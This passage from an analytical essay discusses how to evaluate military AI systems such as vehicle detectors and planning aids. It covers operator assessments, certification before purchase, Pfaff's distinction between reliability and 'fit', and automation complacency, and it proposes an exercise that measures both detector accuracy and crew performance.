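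Operators know things that a laboratory test can miss. The first Maven analysts, who disconnected a detector that kept drawing false boxes, would have been right to fail it on Plummer's assessment. But the Patriot crews of 2003 would probably have given their system a high rating. Only the assessment's question about failing gracefully deals directly with errors, and operators cannot answer it for errors they never see. The assessment would be more useful if it also recorded how often operators accepted right and wrong answers. Operators would also have to repeat it after major updates, which fits Plummer's call for assessments throughout development.

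Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group where Plummer works, has since put more weight on evidence gathered before purchase. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators cannot be expected to solve. It recommends certifying systems before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system can be trusted and where it is likely to fail. It adds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is in the field.

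This is true of some design choices, such as whether an operator can see the old version's answer, but less true of a detector's errors, which may change every 90 days. A certificate issued before the contract describes a version that may be replaced before the first unit receives the system, so the certifier would have to keep testing.

### The argument from fit

Pfaff (2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on test scores in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College. He is mainly concerned with systems that help staffs plan operations and predict what an enemy will do. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, but choosing a plan is closer to a mystery, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on bad reasoning.

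Pfaff concludes that for mysteries, a commander should ask whether people, software and procedures together fit the situation. He judges fit by whether the combined system presents the relevant facts clearly, explains them plausibly, and revises those explanations when events prove them wrong. Staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that their understanding was drifting away from reality.

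He also cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time, and an operator who checks everything corrects 80% of its errors without introducing new ones. Their combined accuracy is 98%. If retraining raises the detector's accuracy to 97% and the operator stops checking, overall accuracy falls to 97%. If retraining raises it to 99%, overall accuracy improves even without checking. Greater reliability is therefore harmful only when the detector's accuracy rises by less than the operator's checking had added, and someone has to measure both to know whether it did.

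Pfaff accepts that measured reliability "is fine for classifier models" that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle check an identification and have a faulty model retrained. He therefore does not disagree with those who put reliability first for the vehicle detector. He may concede too much, since operators often cannot check an identification in practice, and a detector's score can rise while its users perform worse, as the assembly-line experiment showed. The Vincennes is a clear example of poor fit, because the machine was right and the crew misread it.

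His case against reliability is weaker for the planning systems he has in mind. Those systems build plans from reports of where vehicles are, so a detector that misses half the vehicles will spoil the plan however well the staff works together. Many predictions also turn into puzzles once the period they cover has passed. If a system gives a 70% chance that an enemy unit will move within two days, someone can record whether the unit moved and, after enough such predictions, check the system's calibration.

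People also need feedback to judge fit, and they get the least when no one can establish the right answer. A staff working with a fluent planning system may not know when the system has been wrong, like the students who never learned whether their chat assistant was right. This weakens Pfaff's comparison of a commander's trust to a predator's reliance on its senses, which need to succeed only often enough for the animal to survive, because a predator knows when it has missed its prey.

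An exercise can measure both reliability and fit. The organisers would hide vehicles in known places and record how many each version of the detector finds by itself. Comparable crews would then use the two versions on the same terrain, and the organisers would compare the crews' reports and the commander's decisions with where the vehicles actually were. If the new version finds more vehicles alone but its crews report fewer, the problem is how the crews use it, and more training or a different display may help. If it finds fewer alone, the developers should look at the model first.
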